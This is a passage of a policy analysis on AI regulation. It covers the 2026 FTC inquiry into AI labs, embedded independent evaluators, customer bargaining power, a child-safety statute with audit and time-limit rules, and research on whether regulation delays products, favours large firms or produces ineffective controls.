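The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It confirmed this on 30 September 2026, one day after technology leaders signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the inquiry who spoke to Axios (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*).

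This investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing and does not yet require any control, but it could lead to changes. Axios reported later in October that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

The request for marketing materials could matter for the charge about demonstrations. American advertisers must have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, and the FTC has applied this rule to AI. It alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and a 2025 order forbids it to make such claims without evidence.

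The same principle would apply to an AI company that promised a 40% gain in productivity. But a company that shows a video of an agent building a website may not be promising anything measurable. Strict enforcement could therefore encourage companies to run trials or to advertise more vaguely.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

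Anthropic's announcement came a day after the FTC sent its subpoenas, but the company is unlikely to have arranged such access in a day. General public concern and the inquiry, which began in the summer, may have contributed.

This access could make hidden qualities visible to buyers, which would give vendors less reason to neglect them. Its value depends on whom the evaluators answer to. Anderson contrasts two systems for certifying secure computers. Under the older one, the Orange Book, the US government tested products it might buy. Under its successor, Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to test them. METR's staff at Anthropic fall between the two, because their reports are independent but the company can end the arrangement.

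The evaluators also focus mainly on dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models, such as deceiving users. Nobody has asked them to check whether parents can find the settings menu.

### Customers who can refuse to sign

A large business can refuse to buy a product until the vendor adds a control. At $30 per user per month, a customer with 10,000 staff pays $3.6 million a year, enough to employ several engineers. A parent whose child uses a free chatbot cannot apply the same pressure, because there is no purchase to refuse.

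Even large customers often have to wait for controls, as the US government did for Microsoft's audit logs. Customers have the most power before they sign a contract, and lose some of it once leaving becomes expensive.

Large customers also bargain in their own interest. An employer may ask for detailed records of its staff's work, which the staff might not want the vendor to provide, but it has little reason to demand protection for people outside the organization.

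Governments can give children and bystanders some of the power that customers have. Under Adam's Law, a public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. If the company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of paying that, its expected cost would be $5 million, more than it would lose if the business customer above left for a year.

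Grok's image editing shows how outside pressure can lead to controls that protect people other than the user. Women in the edited photos had complained for weeks without getting the feature restricted. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X said it had blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing. The publicity and the regulators' actions came at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

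### Do rules delay useful products?

Italy's ban offers a rare chance to measure what people lose when a regulator takes an AI product away. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, as many people found ways around the block. A later version, covering more than 36,000 programmers, found that experienced programmers did less routine work during the ban, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The ban therefore disrupted some people's work, but probably not for long.

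Permanent rules can do more damage, because some products never appear. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million Android apps. It estimated that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, drove about a third of available apps off the market and halved launches of new ones. The study did not measure the gain in privacy, which has to be weighed against these losses.

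Adam's Law could also slow releases, because it requires a risk assessment before each major version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and a month-long assessment would take up more than a third of that time if the company stopped other work to do it. The delay could be shorter, because OpenAI can assess risks while it finishes the model, and the law accepts one assessment for a set of comparable chatbots.

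### Do rules favour large companies?

Compliance often costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. A $1 million audit would cost a start-up with $10 million in revenue 10% of that revenue, but a company with $10 billion only 0.01%. The American Innovators Network, a trade group, raised this objection to a companion bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

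Evidence from the GDPR supports the concern. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the law took effect in 2018. Websites tended to keep the large suppliers, especially Google, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The number of suppliers that websites used recovered by the end of 2018.

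California tried to limit this effect by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. But companies below that threshold can still cause serious harm. Character.AI reportedly earned tens of millions of dollars a year, and at that revenue it would have been exempt even with millions of users. For larger companies, the first audits are due by January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released after that.

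### Do rules produce controls that don't work?

A company can comply with a rule without making anyone safer. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) studied American hospitals when many states excused organisations from reporting lost data if they had encrypted it. It found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption, and losses through staff fraud and missing equipment increased. Encryption cannot stop a dishonest employee who has the password, and hospitals may have become less careful after adopting it.

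Time limits for children raise a similar doubt. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. *No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming in One Segment of the Video Games Industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell after the rule, perhaps because some companies did not enforce it and children borrowed adults' accounts. The records didn't show players' ages, so the study could have missed a change confined to minors.

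The two-hour limit in Adam's Law could fail in the same way if teenagers open several accounts or switch between companies, since it counts only time spent with one company's chatbots. As one safeguard against useless controls, the law requires companies to test with children and parents, by January 2028 and every two years after that, whether they can find and use the safety features.
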